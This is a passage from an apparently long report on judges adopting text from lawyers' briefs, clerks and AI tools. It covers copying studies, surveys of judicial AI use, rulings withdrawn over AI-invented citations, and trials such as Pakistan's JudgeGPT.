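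| Worker's brief | Employer's motion | Judge accepted the defense | Judge rejected it | Judge didn't discuss it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cited contrary cases | Granted | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| Cited contrary cases | Denied | 0 | 7 | 8 |
| Cited none | Granted | 18 | 1 | 40 |
| Cited none | Denied | 0 | 2 | 8 |

Judges who ruled for the employer and discussed the defense nearly always accepted it, whatever the worker's lawyer had written, while judges who ruled for the worker never accepted it. The gap between 86 and 30 percent therefore comes almost entirely from who won. The best remaining evidence for Moss's view is that judges who denied the motion expressly rejected the defense in 7 of 15 cases after a good brief, but in only 2 of 10 after a weak one. He acknowledges that such differences are not statistically significant in so small a sample.

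The study is better evidence that lawyers often leave out important law than that judges fail to make up for it. It also doesn't measure copying, since a judge can accept an unanswered argument and still write the whole decision in their own words. Over ten years, judges in the federal trial courts of the two regions mentioned the same-actor defense in 127 decisions and "hostile work environment" in 3,400. Few of them would have known the contrary cases from memory, so a lawyer's omission could go unnoticed. Lee Rosenthal, a federal trial judge, said after hearing Moss's early results that workers' briefs often fell short of what judges needed for "reaching more accurate results".

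In *Does Lawyering Matter?*, Tippett, Alexander and colleagues (2022) used machine learning to test whether the briefs in 444 employment cases predicted who would win summary judgment. They scored each method from 0, no better than chance, to 1, perfect prediction. A method that used only whether a brief came from the side requesting summary judgment scored 0.481, because judges granted 76 percent of the motions. A model based on the citations that briefs shared with other briefs scored about the same, at 0.477. Its most useful input was how often other briefs citing the same cases had won. Measures of writing style added very little, and sentence length added nothing.

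Tippett and colleagues conclude that good lawyering may largely be good research. But one of the model's inputs was based on comparing each brief only with briefs from the same side of a motion, which gave the model partial information about which side had filed it. When they tested each side's briefs separately, the scores fell to between 0.18 and 0.19, only slightly better than chance.

The citations may also reflect the strength of the case. One of the most predictive precedents, *Hawkins v. PepsiCo*, held that a personality conflict can be a lawful reason for firing someone. A lawyer will cite it when the client's facts resemble that case, and such a client might have won even with a poor brief. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Does the Quality of Brief Writing Affect the Outcome of Supreme Court Decisions?*, a study by Feldman and Corley suggests that writing quality may matter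 less to Supreme Court outcomes than many lawyers think. None of this work tests whether judges reason better when they borrow from a better brief.

### How a borrowed phrase becomes precedent

If a trial judge copies a mistake from a brief, it may affect only the people in that case. But a copied mistake in a Supreme Court opinion can spread, because later courts cite the opinion and have no reason to look for the brief behind it.

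*Constitutional Precedent of Amicus Briefs* (Huang and Roemheld, 2016), a course project by two Stanford students, traced this process by comparing 3,196 amicus briefs with the Court's majority opinions from the 2007 to 2011 terms. The students used WCopyfind but raised the minimum match from six words to ten, which left 21,361 matches. They then searched a legal database for each phrase and kept the 944 that no court had used before the Supreme Court did and that at least one court had used since.

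The search looked for exact wording, so a small change to an old quotation could make it seem new. Huang and Roemheld therefore checked 100 of the phrases by hand: the 50 that courts had repeated most often and 50 chosen at random from the rest. They confirmed seven, six of them from the random group, and estimate from this that the full set contains about 110. Because only six of the 50 random phrases were confirmed, the true number could plausibly be from about 40 to 220.

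Their most widely repeated example comes from *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), in which the Court ruled that about 1.5 million women could not sue Wal-Mart as a single group. The chipmaker Intel had filed an amicus brief supporting Wal-Mart that quoted a sentence from a law professor's article on when people can sue as a group. Justice Scalia quoted the same sentence in the Court's opinion. By 2016, courts had repeated the wording in 108 cases, making one scholar's description part of the law.

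Scalia credited the professor, and he or a clerk may have found the article without Intel's help. The students checked for such phrases in the papers asking the Court to take the case, but they don't describe checking the merits briefs. Only one of the seven examples used wording that originated with the group that filed the brief. An association of state chief justices had written about public trust in the courts, and the Supreme Court quoted it by name in a case about a judge whose campaign had received $3 million from one side. Later courts repeated that quotation nine times.

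Courts may quote a sentence because it states a difficult rule well, so repetition doesn't show that the phrases are bad law. But false statements can be repeated in the same way, and Huang and Roemheld cite research by law professor Allison Orr Larsen on the Court's reliance on doubtful factual claims in amicus briefs. Trial judges may add to the problem by explaining some decisions and not others. Nancy Gertner, a retired federal judge whom Moss quotes, says that judges are encouraged to write detailed decisions when they grant summary judgment and to write nothing when they deny it. Later judges who look for reasoning to reuse will then find mostly the arguments that worked for employers.

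### Reversals, citations and clerks

Comparing how often higher courts reverse copied rulings and other rulings is a poor way to judge their quality, because reversal depends on how closely the higher court looks. Mississippi's courts once gave a trial judge's findings less deference if the judge had copied them from one side. A ruling quoted in Better Chancery's *Which Way to go on Proposed Findings?* (2014) says that appeal judges examine such findings "with greater care". The state's supreme court has since abolished the rule, as Better Chancery's *A Bluewater Bravo* (2016) explains. Such a change could alter how often copied findings survive an appeal, even if their quality stayed the same.

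An appeals court may also object to the copying itself. The Minnesota Court of Appeals (2025) criticized a trial judge for adopting one side's draft wholesale, because this cast doubt on whether the judge had exercised independent judgment. A researcher who counted such criticism as evidence of error would be assuming that copying makes the reasoning worse.

Indirect evidence on whether saving time improves decisions is mixed. In *Does Judicial Capacity Affect Appellate Outcomes?*, Howell (2026) used more than 700,000 opinions from 24 state appeals courts to study what happened after legislatures added judges. If overworked judges tend to uphold rulings out of habit, adding judges should lead to more reversals. Howell found no statistically significant effect, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out an effect.

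Ash and MacLeod measure quality by how often later courts cite an opinion. In earlier work they found that state supreme court judges who had more time wrote longer, more detailed opinions, which later courts cited more. This supports copying only if judges spend the time they save on the rest of the opinion. If the extra time helped because the judges did more of their own writing, the finding counts against copying. Citations measure how useful an opinion is to other courts, but Ash and MacLeod stress that a much-cited decision may still be wrong.

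Clerks' drafts are another comparison, since a judge who signs one is also adopting someone else's text. Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, argued that inexperienced clerks write long, formulaic opinions full of citations because they lack confidence. Mascini and Holvast (2023) tested this in *Does Delegation of Drafting Duties to Law Clerks Result in Judgments*, using 4,642 Dutch administrative cases. Dutch clerks write most of the drafts, and some have worked in the courts longer than the judges. As expected, the more experienced clerks' judgments relied less on standard wording and had fewer legal references. But they were longer, which Posner's account doesn't predict. The study suggests that the drafter's skill affects the text, but it doesn't show whether the judgments were correct.

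A clerk can also affect what the judge decides. In *Legal Rasputins?*, Bonica, Chilton and colleagues compared Supreme Court clerks' political donations with the justices' votes and found that clerks had a modest influence overall but a substantial one in high-profile cases. Clerks are an imperfect model for briefs, because a clerk talks to the justice throughout the year and has no client.

### Opinions that "won't write"

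Judges sometimes say that an opinion "won't write", meaning that they can't find sound reasons for the result they have chosen. Some then change the result. A judge who copies an explanation instead of writing one loses this check.

Posner, himself a judge, made a version of this argument. He thought judges reach their conclusions partly by writing, so handing the draft to a clerk turns the judge "from a draftsman to an editor" and makes the opinion less deliberative. Mascini and Holvast report this view but don't test it. It is hard to test because a judge who changes a decision after a failed draft usually leaves no public record of the change.

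Judges can avoid this check without copying. Richard Arnold, another federal appeals judge, described one way in a passage that Bennardo and Chew quote. A judge who wants a result that is hard to justify can, if the colleagues on the case agree, put it in an unpublished opinion, "sweeping the difficulties under the rug". So writing disciplines judges only when they must give reasons that others will examine.

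In Llewellyn's view, a competent lawyer can build a technically perfect case for either side. If so, a judge who is willing to write an opinion can find an argument for almost any outcome. In a difficult case, the judge is restrained by a reluctance to sign a bad argument, but must first notice that the argument is bad. A lawyer's polished draft makes this harder because the lawyer has already smoothed over the weak step.

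The best reply is that a careful editor can find the weak step too. An editor can look up each citation and check whether each conclusion follows, perhaps with more detachment than the writer. Close supervision does seem to affect the text. Mascini and Holvast describe a study of two Supreme Court justices in which clerks' personal styles were easier to detect in the opinions of the justice who gave them more freedom. Kagan rewrites her clerks' drafts almost completely, which shows there is no sharp line between editing and writing.

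But editing can become a formality. An interviewee at the European Union's Court of Justice described veteran legal assistants who no longer accept their judges' corrections and return drafts unchanged to judges who trust them too much to notice.

Even a conscientious editor mostly checks the sentences on the page. Suppose, in the lease dispute, that the tenant gave only twenty days' notice and her lawyer's draft doesn't mention the date. Every sentence about text messages might be correct, and a judge editing the draft could approve them all without noticing the omission. A judge writing from scratch would have to state when she gave notice, and would probably count the days. A judge who also had the landlord's draft would find the date there. Editing therefore seems most likely to be an adequate substitute for writing when the judge has a serious draft from each side, and least likely when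 only the winner has supplied one.

### The experiment that would settle it

To isolate the effect of copying, researchers would need to give judges the same case and vary which draft opinions they receive. Every judge would get the full record and both sides' briefs, so that no group knew more than another. Some would write their opinion without a draft, some would get a draft from one side, and others would get one from each side. Half of each group would have a tight deadline, which would show whether a draft helps more when time is short.

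The cases would have to be simulated, because the researchers would plant known faults in the drafts, such as a misquoted witness and a missing precedent. Experienced lawyers would grade the opinions without knowing which judges had received a draft. They would look for the planted faults and any new ones, and check whether each opinion answers the losing side's best argument. If copying frees time for hard questions, the judges with drafts should do better at answering that argument, even if they miss some planted faults.

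A less artificial study could use a practice of Frank Easterbrook, the appeals judge who criticized copying from briefs. Bodwin, Rosenthal and Yoon (2012) explain in *A Statistical Approach to Judicial Authorship* that he writes his own opinions but lets each clerk draft one. If a judge like him chose the clerk's case by lottery, researchers could compare how later courts treated the opinions he wrote and the ones his clerks drafted. Each clerk would supply only one opinion, so the study would need many judges or many years.

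## What surveys and court cases show about judges using AI

Some judges already work from drafts written by AI. In December 2025, researchers at Northwestern University surveyed a random sample of US federal judges, and 61.6 percent of those who replied had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work. Few used one often, and hardly any reported using one to write rulings. But earlier that year, two federal judges withdrew rulings that their staff had prepared with a chatbot, and an appeals court later took one of the cases away from its judge. The survey probably misses some use, because judges may not know, or may not want to say, how their chambers use AI. Court cases miss more, because they usually begin after someone notices a mistake.

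### What federal judges reported

The researchers listed 1,738 federal bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges and drew 502 at random, taking the same proportion of each type, according to the legal technology site LawNext. Of the 112 who replied, about 5 percent used AI daily, 17 percent weekly, 20 percent monthly, 20 percent rarely and 38 percent never. Among bankruptcy judges, 32 percent used it at least weekly, compared with 14 percent of district judges, who preside over most federal trials.

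Much of this use is close to what judges did before. The most common tool was the AI research feature in Westlaw, a legal database that judges have searched for decades, and 38 percent of the judges had used it. ChatGPT came second at 29 percent. Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says* puts CoCounsel, another legal product, third at nearly 21 percent. The tasks that judges reported are mostly research and reading:

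| Task | Judges who use AI for it |
|---|---|
| Legal research | 30% |
| Reviewing documents | 15.5% |
| Drafting documents not filed in a case, such as letters | 7.3% |
| Summarizing text or audio | 7.3% |
| Preparing timelines | 5.5% |
| Informing decisions | 4.5% |
| Editing filed documents | 2.7% |
| Drafting filed documents, such as orders and opinions | 1.8% |
| Making decisions | 1.8% |

Each 1.8 percent is about two judges, and it is hard to know what those two meant by having AI "make decisions".

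About three-fifths of these judges use AI according to one question, and about half according to another. When the researchers listed tools by name, 38 percent of judges said they never used any of them. When the researchers asked about tasks, 51 percent said they did not use AI in their work. Some judges probably don't think of a feature inside Westlaw as AI, and one asked whether text prediction would count.

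Judges also don't always know whether their staff use AI. About 40 percent said that others in their chambers used it for legal research, and 30 percent said they did so themselves, but one wrote, "I am not certain whether they use any type of AI." Another described a clerk who finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write one on the same question. Ten of the 11 cases in the AI version were fake.

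Judges' chambers have no common rule on AI. About 7 percent of surveyed judges permit and encourage its use, 26 percent permit it, 18 percent discourage it, 20 percent formally prohibit it, and 24 percent have no official policy. These categories overlap in practice. One judge who permits AI has "a firm policy" against letting it generate orders or opinions, while another who prohibits it lets clerks use it for research in Westlaw. Nearly half of the judges said that court administrators had offered no AI training.

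Only 22.3 percent of the judges surveyed replied, which limits the conclusions these figures can support. The researchers give a margin of error of about nine percentage points, but this covers only chance variation in sampling and assumes that the 390 judges who didn't reply resemble the 112 who did. The share for the whole sample could range from 14 percent, if none of the 390 used AI, to 91 percent, if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but the researchers warn that judges with strong opinions about AI may have been more willing to answer.

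The figure for drafting is the least reliable. With so few judges, the true share could by chance alone be anywhere from about 0.5 to 6 percent, or roughly 10 to 110 of the 1,738. The survey also went out about six weeks after the public learned that AI had introduced errors into two federal judges' rulings, when few of their colleagues would have been eager to admit drafting with it.

### Deciding first and drafting afterward

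*Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings* (Wu, 2026) describes how Xavier Rodriguez, a federal trial judge in Texas and one of the survey's authors, uses AI. Before a hearing, he gives the filings to an AI tool to get a timeline of the case, which he says would take a clerk 30 to 60 minutes. He may also ask it for questions to put to the lawyers, or for weaknesses in the plaintiff's argument. In areas of law he knows well, he sometimes has the tool draft the ruling, but only after he has decided who wins.

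Supreme Court justices also vote before anyone drafts the opinion. This order guards against the most obvious danger, that the model will pick the winner, but it does less for the quality of the reasons. A language model can usually produce a fluent justification for either side, so a judge who has picked the wrong result may never find that the opinion "won't write". Rodriguez sensibly limits his use of AI to areas he knows well, where he is more likely to notice a bad argument.

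Rodriguez's decision also depends on the tool more than the order suggests. He told Wu that in a hypothetical age discrimination case, he would upload all the evidence and ask the tool to identify statements that appear discriminatory. If it missed one, he would make up his own mind on an incomplete record. He calls the tool "an extra set of eyes", which is accurate if he also reads the evidence himself, though the more of it he reads, the less time the tool saves him.

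State judges, whom the Northwestern survey didn't cover, are using AI too. Christopher Patterson, chief judge of a Florida circuit court, told Wu that having a draft to improve "always reduces the time, as opposed to starting from scratch." Samantha Jessner, a judge in Los Angeles, is testing a research and drafting tool from a start-up called Learned Hand. The company says the Michigan Supreme Court and trial courts in ten states use it. Patterson, Jessner and Rodriguez all said they don't let AI decide how they rule.

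### More use and little disclosure in Brazil

Brazil's courts adopted AI early, probably in part to cope with an enormous caseload. The National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees most of them, surveyed judges and court staff for *O uso da Inteligência Artificial Generativa no Poder Judiciário Brasileiro* (2024). About half reported some experience with generative AI, according to a summary by Justen (2026). *IA já está em 59% dos órgãos públicos* (Camargo, July 2026) reported that 94 percent of judicial bodies used AI, compared with 59 percent of federal and state bodies overall. That survey counted institutions, so a court that uses AI only to sort files counts as much as one where every judge drafts with it.

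Motta (2026) reported the most recent figures on judges themselves in December 2026, in *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna*. Judges' use of AI had shot up, according to CNJ data, and only 5.5 percent of judges systematically disclose it. A Brazilian who loses a case can therefore seldom tell from the ruling whether the judge used AI.

Roberto Luiz Corcioli Filho, a São Paulo judge, says he uses AI because of his workload. He moved from a domestic violence court to a civil court in 2025, and he told Galf (2026), in *Judiciário vive transição da IA sob entusiasmo, desconfiança e desafios para controle*, that he would not have moved if he had been unwilling to use AI, because the work was so voluminous and repetitive. He says that he and his staff check everything and do not delegate blindly. Nobody outside his chambers can easily confirm that, and the same is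 true of Rodriguez.

### Two withdrawn rulings

AI-written text can enter a ruling in three ways. A judge's staff can generate it, a party's lawyer can put it in a proposed order that the judge signs, or a lawyer can put it in an ordinary filing that the judge later copies from. The two best-known American failures began with judges' staff.

On June 30, 2025, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey refused to dismiss a suit in which investors accused the drug company CorMedix of misleading them. Twenty-two days later, a lawyer for the company sent him a letter pointing out a series of errors in his ruling. The lawyer did not mention AI, according to Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings*. In October, Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked Neals whether AI was responsible. Grassley (2025) listed three kinds of error: statements attributed to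 the defendants that they said they had never made, quotations attributed to decisions that did not contain them, and misstated outcomes of earlier cases.

Neals (2025) replied that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for the legal research without permission and against a chambers policy that Neals had given only orally. He said the document was an early draft that his chambers had released by mistake before the usual reviews and citation checks. He withdrew it, put the policy in writing, and took what he called "appropriate action" regarding the intern.

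In late August, Neals issued a corrected opinion that again refused to dismiss the suit. He may have decided on that result before the intern did any research, in which case ChatGPT affected his reasons but not the outcome. But he may also have been reluctant to change a result he had already announced, and CorMedix cannot tell which happened.

The errors in Mississippi were stranger and took longer to resolve. On July 20, 2025, Judge Henry Wingate issued a temporary order against a state law that restricts diversity, equity and inclusion programs in public schools and universities. According to *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026), the order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case, quoted four phrases that do not appear in the law, and cited declarations from four people who do not appear in the record.

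The state's lawyers objected within two days. Wingate granted their motion to correct the record the next day, as Grassley noted in a separate letter to him. Wingate replaced the order with one backdated to July 20, called the inaccuracies "clerical", and refused to put the original back on the public docket. He explained the cause only in October, after Grassley asked. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity "strictly as a foundational drafting assistant" to compile public information from the docket. Like Neals, he said an early draft had gone out without the standard review, which he called "a lapse in human oversight". A second clerk now reviews every draft, and staff attach a printed copy of each cited case.

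Vance and Bose (2026) reported in *Federal appeals court weighs Mississippi DEI ban* that the state then asked the Fifth Circuit for a new judge, partly because of the AI-written order. On October 22, 2026, the appeals court vacated the longer-lasting injunction Wingate had since issued and ordered the district's chief judge to reassign the case. It did not decide whether the law is constitutional, and it imposed no sanction.

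Judge Jerry Smith wrote that the proceedings had been "a botch job, to say the least", according to *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026). The opinion is less definite about the cause than some of the coverage. Law360's *'Grave Errors'* reports that the court blamed the errors on careless use of AI, but by Robinson's account the court relied on Wingate's own explanation of how they arose. Smith did write that the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", had ignored and manipulated the law to serve a policy agenda. That remark is a jibe at the judge and leaves open who or what produced the legal analysis. One other judge on the panel joined Smith's reasoning, while the third, Catharina Haynes, agreed only with the paragraph that sets out the result.

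Wingate's explanation that one draft skipped review does not account for the corrected order, which still cited a Fourth Circuit decision, *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, that does not exist. The news site Mississippi Today had questioned that citation in July 2025, and the citation was still in the order when the appeals court heard the case 13 months later. Either nobody looked up the cases in the corrected order, or someone did and missed one. Wingate wrote that by "clerical" he had meant a failure to confirm information, not errors in "core legal reasoning". But the appeals court also thought he had misread Supreme Court precedent, and nobody has established whether that misreading came from Perplexity, the clerk or the judge.

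Each judge traced the error to a junior person's use of AI in his chambers and said he had dealt with that person. Bloomberg Government's *Judges Admit to AI Use After Made-Up Rulings Called Out* (2025) notes that this raised questions about how closely judges read what goes out under their names. Neither judge said in his letter whether he had read the draft before its release.

### A proposed order with invented cases

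The Georgia Court of Appeals decided *Shahid v. Esaam* on June 30, 2025, the same day that Neals's draft reached the docket. A woman had asked a trial court to reopen her divorce, arguing that her husband had not tried hard enough to notify her of the case. The judge refused. The order, which the husband's lawyer had apparently drafted, relied on two cases that do not exist.

She pointed this out on appeal. The lawyer answered with a brief citing 11 more cases that were invented or irrelevant, and used one of the invented ones to request attorney's fees. The appeals court threw out the order, sent the case back to the trial court, and fined the lawyer $2,500. The court could only guess that AI had produced the citations.

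Only the lawyer was penalized, although American courts normally treat a signed draft as the judge's own. A search for either case would have exposed the order before the judge signed it. The husband's lawyer had no interest in searching, and the judge evidently relied on the lawyer. Judges in Harris County relied on prosecutors in the same way, but those prosecutors at least knew the files. In *Shahid*, possibly nobody had read the supposed law before it became the basis of a court order.

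### AI text in ordinary filings

A judge who never uses AI can still issue AI-written text by copying it from a lawyer. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, measured how much of this text now reaches US federal courts. They randomly selected 200 civil complaints from each year from 2019 through early 2026 and ran all 1,600 through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. They counted a complaint as containing AI-generated text if Pangram gave any positive probability that it did.

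| Filing year | Complaints flagged, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| 2019–2022 | 1 in all four years together |
| 2023 | 2 (1.0%) |
| 2024 | 7 (3.5%) |
| 2025 | 21 (10.5%) |
| Early 2026 | 36 (18.0%) |

The complaints from before 2023 test for false alarms, since almost nobody could have written them with a capable model. There was one false alarm in 800, and even if the true rate were five times as high, it would explain only one or two of the 36 complaints flagged in 2026. The small sample is a bigger source of error. Allowing for that alone, the true share could be between about 13 and 24 percent.

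The program also misses some AI text, between 0.5 and 3.8 percent in an evaluation that Shah and Levy cite, depending on the model and the threshold. It may miss more when a lawyer has rewritten a model's draft line by line. Shah and Levy's source of documents probably lowers the count too. They used a public archive that depends on uploads, mostly from lawyers, journalists and researchers, so it has too few complaints from people who represent themselves. If those people use AI more than lawyers do, the true share is higher.

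But a flagged complaint is only weak evidence about rulings. It may contain just one AI-written passage, and unlike a brief, it opens a lawsuit by setting out the plaintiff's version of the facts. Judges do draw on complaints, especially when a defendant asks for dismissal, because they must then assume the alleged facts are true. The copying studies, however, mostly measured briefs, which Shah and Levy did not test.

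Running the detector on rulings wouldn't show whether a flagged passage came from the judge's own use of a chatbot or from a filing the judge copied. Researchers could distinguish the two by first running the detector on the filings and then using a program such as WCopyfind to look for the flagged passages in the ruling. Nobody seems to have done this yet.

AI may also add to the pressure to copy. For two decades, about 11 percent of federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' suits, involved someone without a lawyer, but in the 2025 fiscal year 16.8 percent did. By mid-2025, docket entries in the first 180 days of such cases had grown by 158 percent per court over the level before capable AI models, and each entry takes some of the court's time. Shah and Levy don't claim to have proved that AI caused the increase, though the timing and the concentration in simpler kinds of case fit that explanation.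 Cases are not yet taking longer. If judges copy to save effort, more filings without more judges should lead to more copying, from documents that increasingly contain AI text.

### An annulment in Argentina and a disclosure in Colombia

In October 2025, an appeals court in Esquel, in southern Argentina, annulled a criminal conviction because the trial judge's ruling still contained a chatbot's cover note. The note introduced a rewritten section of the ruling as "ready to copy and paste". The appeals judges ordered a new trial before a different judge. They objected to not knowing how much of the reasoning the judge had handed over to the chatbot, so they did not need to find a mistake in the section.

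American courts have been more forgiving of similar traces. In Harris County's death penalty cases, higher courts usually deferred to findings that still carried the title of the prosecutors' draft. This may be because a prosecutor's draft comes from a known participant, and the other side could, at least in principle, respond to it. A defendant in Esquel could not have known that the judge was using a chatbot or responded to what it wrote.

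In early 2023, Juan Manuel Padilla, a judge in Cartagena, Colombia, ruled on whether an autistic child's family had to contribute to the cost of treatment. He put several legal questions to ChatGPT and disclosed this by printing the questions and answers in the ruling. In judgment T-323 of 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court found no violation of due process, because Padilla had reached and reasoned his decision before he consulted ChatGPT. It also called for guidelines on judges' use of AI. The court could check ChatGPT's role because Padilla had printed the exchange. If he had merged the answers into his own prose, the court would have had to rely on his account, as the Fifth Circuit did with Wingate.

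### Rules for judges' own drafting

The US federal judiciary has guidance on AI, but no binding national rule on drafting with it. A task force of judges and court staff issued interim guidance on July 31, 2025, shortly after the errors in New Jersey and Mississippi came to light. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) summarized it for the Senate. The guidance cautions judges and staff against delegating "core judicial functions" such as deciding cases, and recommends "extreme caution" if they use AI on novel legal questions. They should independently verify all AI output, and they remain accountable for it. The guidance recommends only that users consider whether to disclose their use of AI, and to whom.

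The Administrative Office's summary of federal guidance doesn't prohibit judges from drafting opinions with AI, although Shah and Levy write that the guidance does. The summary describes the aim as allowing "use of and experimentation with AI tools". Neals prohibits AI in research and drafting, but only in his own chambers. In a floor speech described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, Grassley urged every federal judge and the judiciary's governing bodies to go further and adopt formal measures. The prospects look poor, as Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that a wider effort to write court rules for AI has stalled over burdens on lawyers, the slow pace of rulemaking and how to define AI.

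In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, published on October 9, 2026, promises a "cautious but positive" approach in which AI will "support but not replace judicial decision-making". It mainly covers how senior judges and officials should choose, test and oversee AI tools. Individual judges still work under separate guidance, last updated in October 2025, which makes them personally responsible for anything produced in their name.

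Brazil has the most specific rule on record-keeping. Under a 2025 CNJ resolution, as amended in 2026, judges may choose whether to mention in a ruling that generative AI helped write it, but the court's internal systems must log the use automatically. Courts keep the log for statistics, monitoring and possible audits (Queiroz, 2026, *Judiciário ganha manual de boas práticas para uso de IA*). A manual from Rio de Janeiro's school for judges allows judges to use AI at practically every stage of preparing a decision, including writing and revising the judgment.

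The log improves on asking judges what they remember, but it may be incomplete. According to Itabira Online, the resolution lets judges buy their own chatbot if their court doesn't supply one, subject to the CNJ's risk criteria. A court's system probably can't record a conversation on a judge's private account unless the judge reports it.

In the United States and Brazil, a party has no general right to know whether AI helped write a ruling. Someone who suspects that it did has to find evidence in the text.

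### Failures that leave no trace

The known failures all had something in them that a reader could spot without evaluating the argument:

| Ruling | What gave it away | Who noticed | When | Who answered for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neals, New Jersey | False quotations and misreported cases | The losing side's lawyer | After 22 days | An intern; the judge explained himself to court administrators |
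| Wingate, Mississippi | Invented parties, witnesses and quotations | The losing side's lawyers | After 2 days | A clerk; 15 months later, the judge lost the case |
| *Shahid*, Georgia | Two invented cases | The losing side | On appeal | The winner's lawyer, who paid $2,500 |
| Esquel, Argentina | A chatbot's cover note | The appeals court | On appeal | The judge, who lost the case |

An invented case is easy to expose because anyone with a legal database can search for it. A ruling that cites real cases but ignores the loser's best argument is much harder to challenge. Lawyers often complain about such omissions, and human judges often make them, so nothing in the text would point to a model. The losing lawyer would probably file an ordinary appeal, and the case would never appear on a list of AI failures.

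This selection can badly distort the public's view of which failures are most common. Suppose that judges issue 1,000 rulings with help from AI. Ten contain an invented case, and 50 contain a serious gap in reasoning that a judge working alone would have avoided. If lawyers trace eight of the invented cases to AI but only two of the reasoning gaps, the public will know of ten failures, and eight of them will be invented cases, even though reasoning gaps were five times as common. These numbers are made up, but any large difference in how easily people detect the two kinds of failure would have a similar effect.

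If newer tools invent fewer cases, the distortion will get worse. Makers of legal AI products told Wu that their tools link to the cases they cite so users can check them. That should reduce invented citations, but a working link doesn't show that the case supports the argument, or that a better case wasn't available. Reported failures could then fall while the quality of the reasoning stayed the same.

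Detection also depends on a party having the means to check the order. CorMedix had a large law firm, and Mississippi had its attorney general. A tenant who loses in eviction court without a lawyer is unlikely to look up every case in the order, and many trial court orders cite no cases. Even when someone did check, the error was not always corrected, as the *Cousins* citation shows.

The same selection hides good uses of AI. If a judge uses a model to find a precedent that both sides missed, the ruling gets better and nobody hears about it. The known cases therefore can't show how often AI makes rulings worse, or whether it does so on average. To find out, researchers would have to check a random sample of rulings and know which ones AI had helped to write. Brazil's logs might eventually make such a study possible.

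## What experiments show about people given AI-written analysis

Unlike text-matching software, an experiment can distinguish a judge who copied an analysis because it was convincing from one who copied it to save time. This is possible because the researchers choose at random who gets the analysis and what it argues.

Suppose 200 judges decide the lease dispute from the same file. Half also get a model's draft ruling for the tenant, and half get one for the landlord. If 70 judges in the first group rule for the tenant and only 50 in the second do, then, chance aside, at least a fifth of the judges would rule differently depending on which draft they got. If both groups rule for the tenant equally often, but judges who agree with their draft copy most of it, the drafts mainly saved them writing.

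Nobody seems to have published an experiment that gave judges AI-written analysis. The closest trials gave judges a chatbot and let them choose what to ask it, or gave law students recommendations to check. They suggest that people work faster with AI-written analysis and catch many, but not all, of its mistakes. Other experiments suggest that people keep most of a model's wording and don't discount advice because it comes from a machine.

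### A chatbot for Pakistan's trial judges

The largest trial took place in Pakistan, which has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) describe building JudgeGPT, a chatbot that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 models, searches about 129,000 Pakistani rulings and statutes, and cites the passages it finds. The volunteers were 1,559 trial judges, about half of the country's total. The researchers randomly assigned 1,197 to receive JudgeGPT and six evening classes on how to use it, 180 to receive JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and 182 to receive only the general course.

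Judges with the specific training sent about 212 prompts each, while those with the general course sent about 25. Court records suggest that in a district where a fifth of the judges had JudgeGPT and the training, courts resolved about 1,848 more cases a year than they otherwise would have, an increase of 6.3 percent. Appeals per resolved case hardly changed.

The increase is surprisingly large. If a fifth of the judges produced all of it, each must have closed about 30 percent more cases. But the trained judges sent only about five prompts a week while deciding roughly 27 cases, which seems too few to save so much work. Some may also have used other chatbots, since 55 percent of the judges without JudgeGPT called themselves frequent users of generative AI. The share of a district's judges who had JudgeGPT also depended on how many had volunteered there, which the researchers didn't randomize.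 They found that the districts were similar beforehand, but the true effect may well be smaller than estimated.

Mehmood and colleagues collected about 4,000 opinions that judges submitted as coursework. The detection program Pangram classified more of the text as AI-generated when the judge had JudgeGPT, although for judges with the specific training the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.194). The researchers also had a GPT model compare opinions that the same judge wrote before and after the course. The model rated the later opinion better in about 59 percent of comparisons for judges with JudgeGPT and the specific training, against 42 percent for judges without JudgeGPT.

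Two Pakistani lawyers who compared a sample of the same opinions agreed with the model 71 percent of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other (73 percent), so the model's preferences are not arbitrary. But a GPT model may favor prose that another GPT model has polished, and readers can't tell from an opinion alone whether the judge ignored important evidence. The researchers conclude only that quality doesn't seem to have fallen. They don't yet know how often higher courts will reverse these rulings.

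The chat logs show what judges asked for, which surveys can't reliably measure. Nearly 60 percent of prompts asked for an explanation of law or procedure. In about a fifth, the judge had apparently settled the conclusion and wanted JudgeGPT to write, edit or format the text. In another fifth, the judge asked what the right decision was, or asked for reasoning or a whole opinion while supplying little. *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026) reports that training lowered the share of inappropriate requests. A fifth of prompts is far more delegation than US federal judges admit to in surveys, though it doesn't mean a fifth of cases.

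Much stronger models than GPT-4 now exist. A newer one would probably give these judges better answers, but might also give them less reason to check.

### Checking a model's recommendations

In Los Angeles, companies that buy unpaid debts sue the people who owe them, and only 6 percent of defendants in debt collection cases respond. When a defendant doesn't respond, the company can ask for a default judgment, a ruling in its favor without a contest. Court attorneys spend about four minutes on each request. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 default judgments the court had granted. They found that 4 percent had defects that should have prevented any judgment, and another 10 percent awarded too much. As in Harris County, the court had little time and accepted one side's paperwork.

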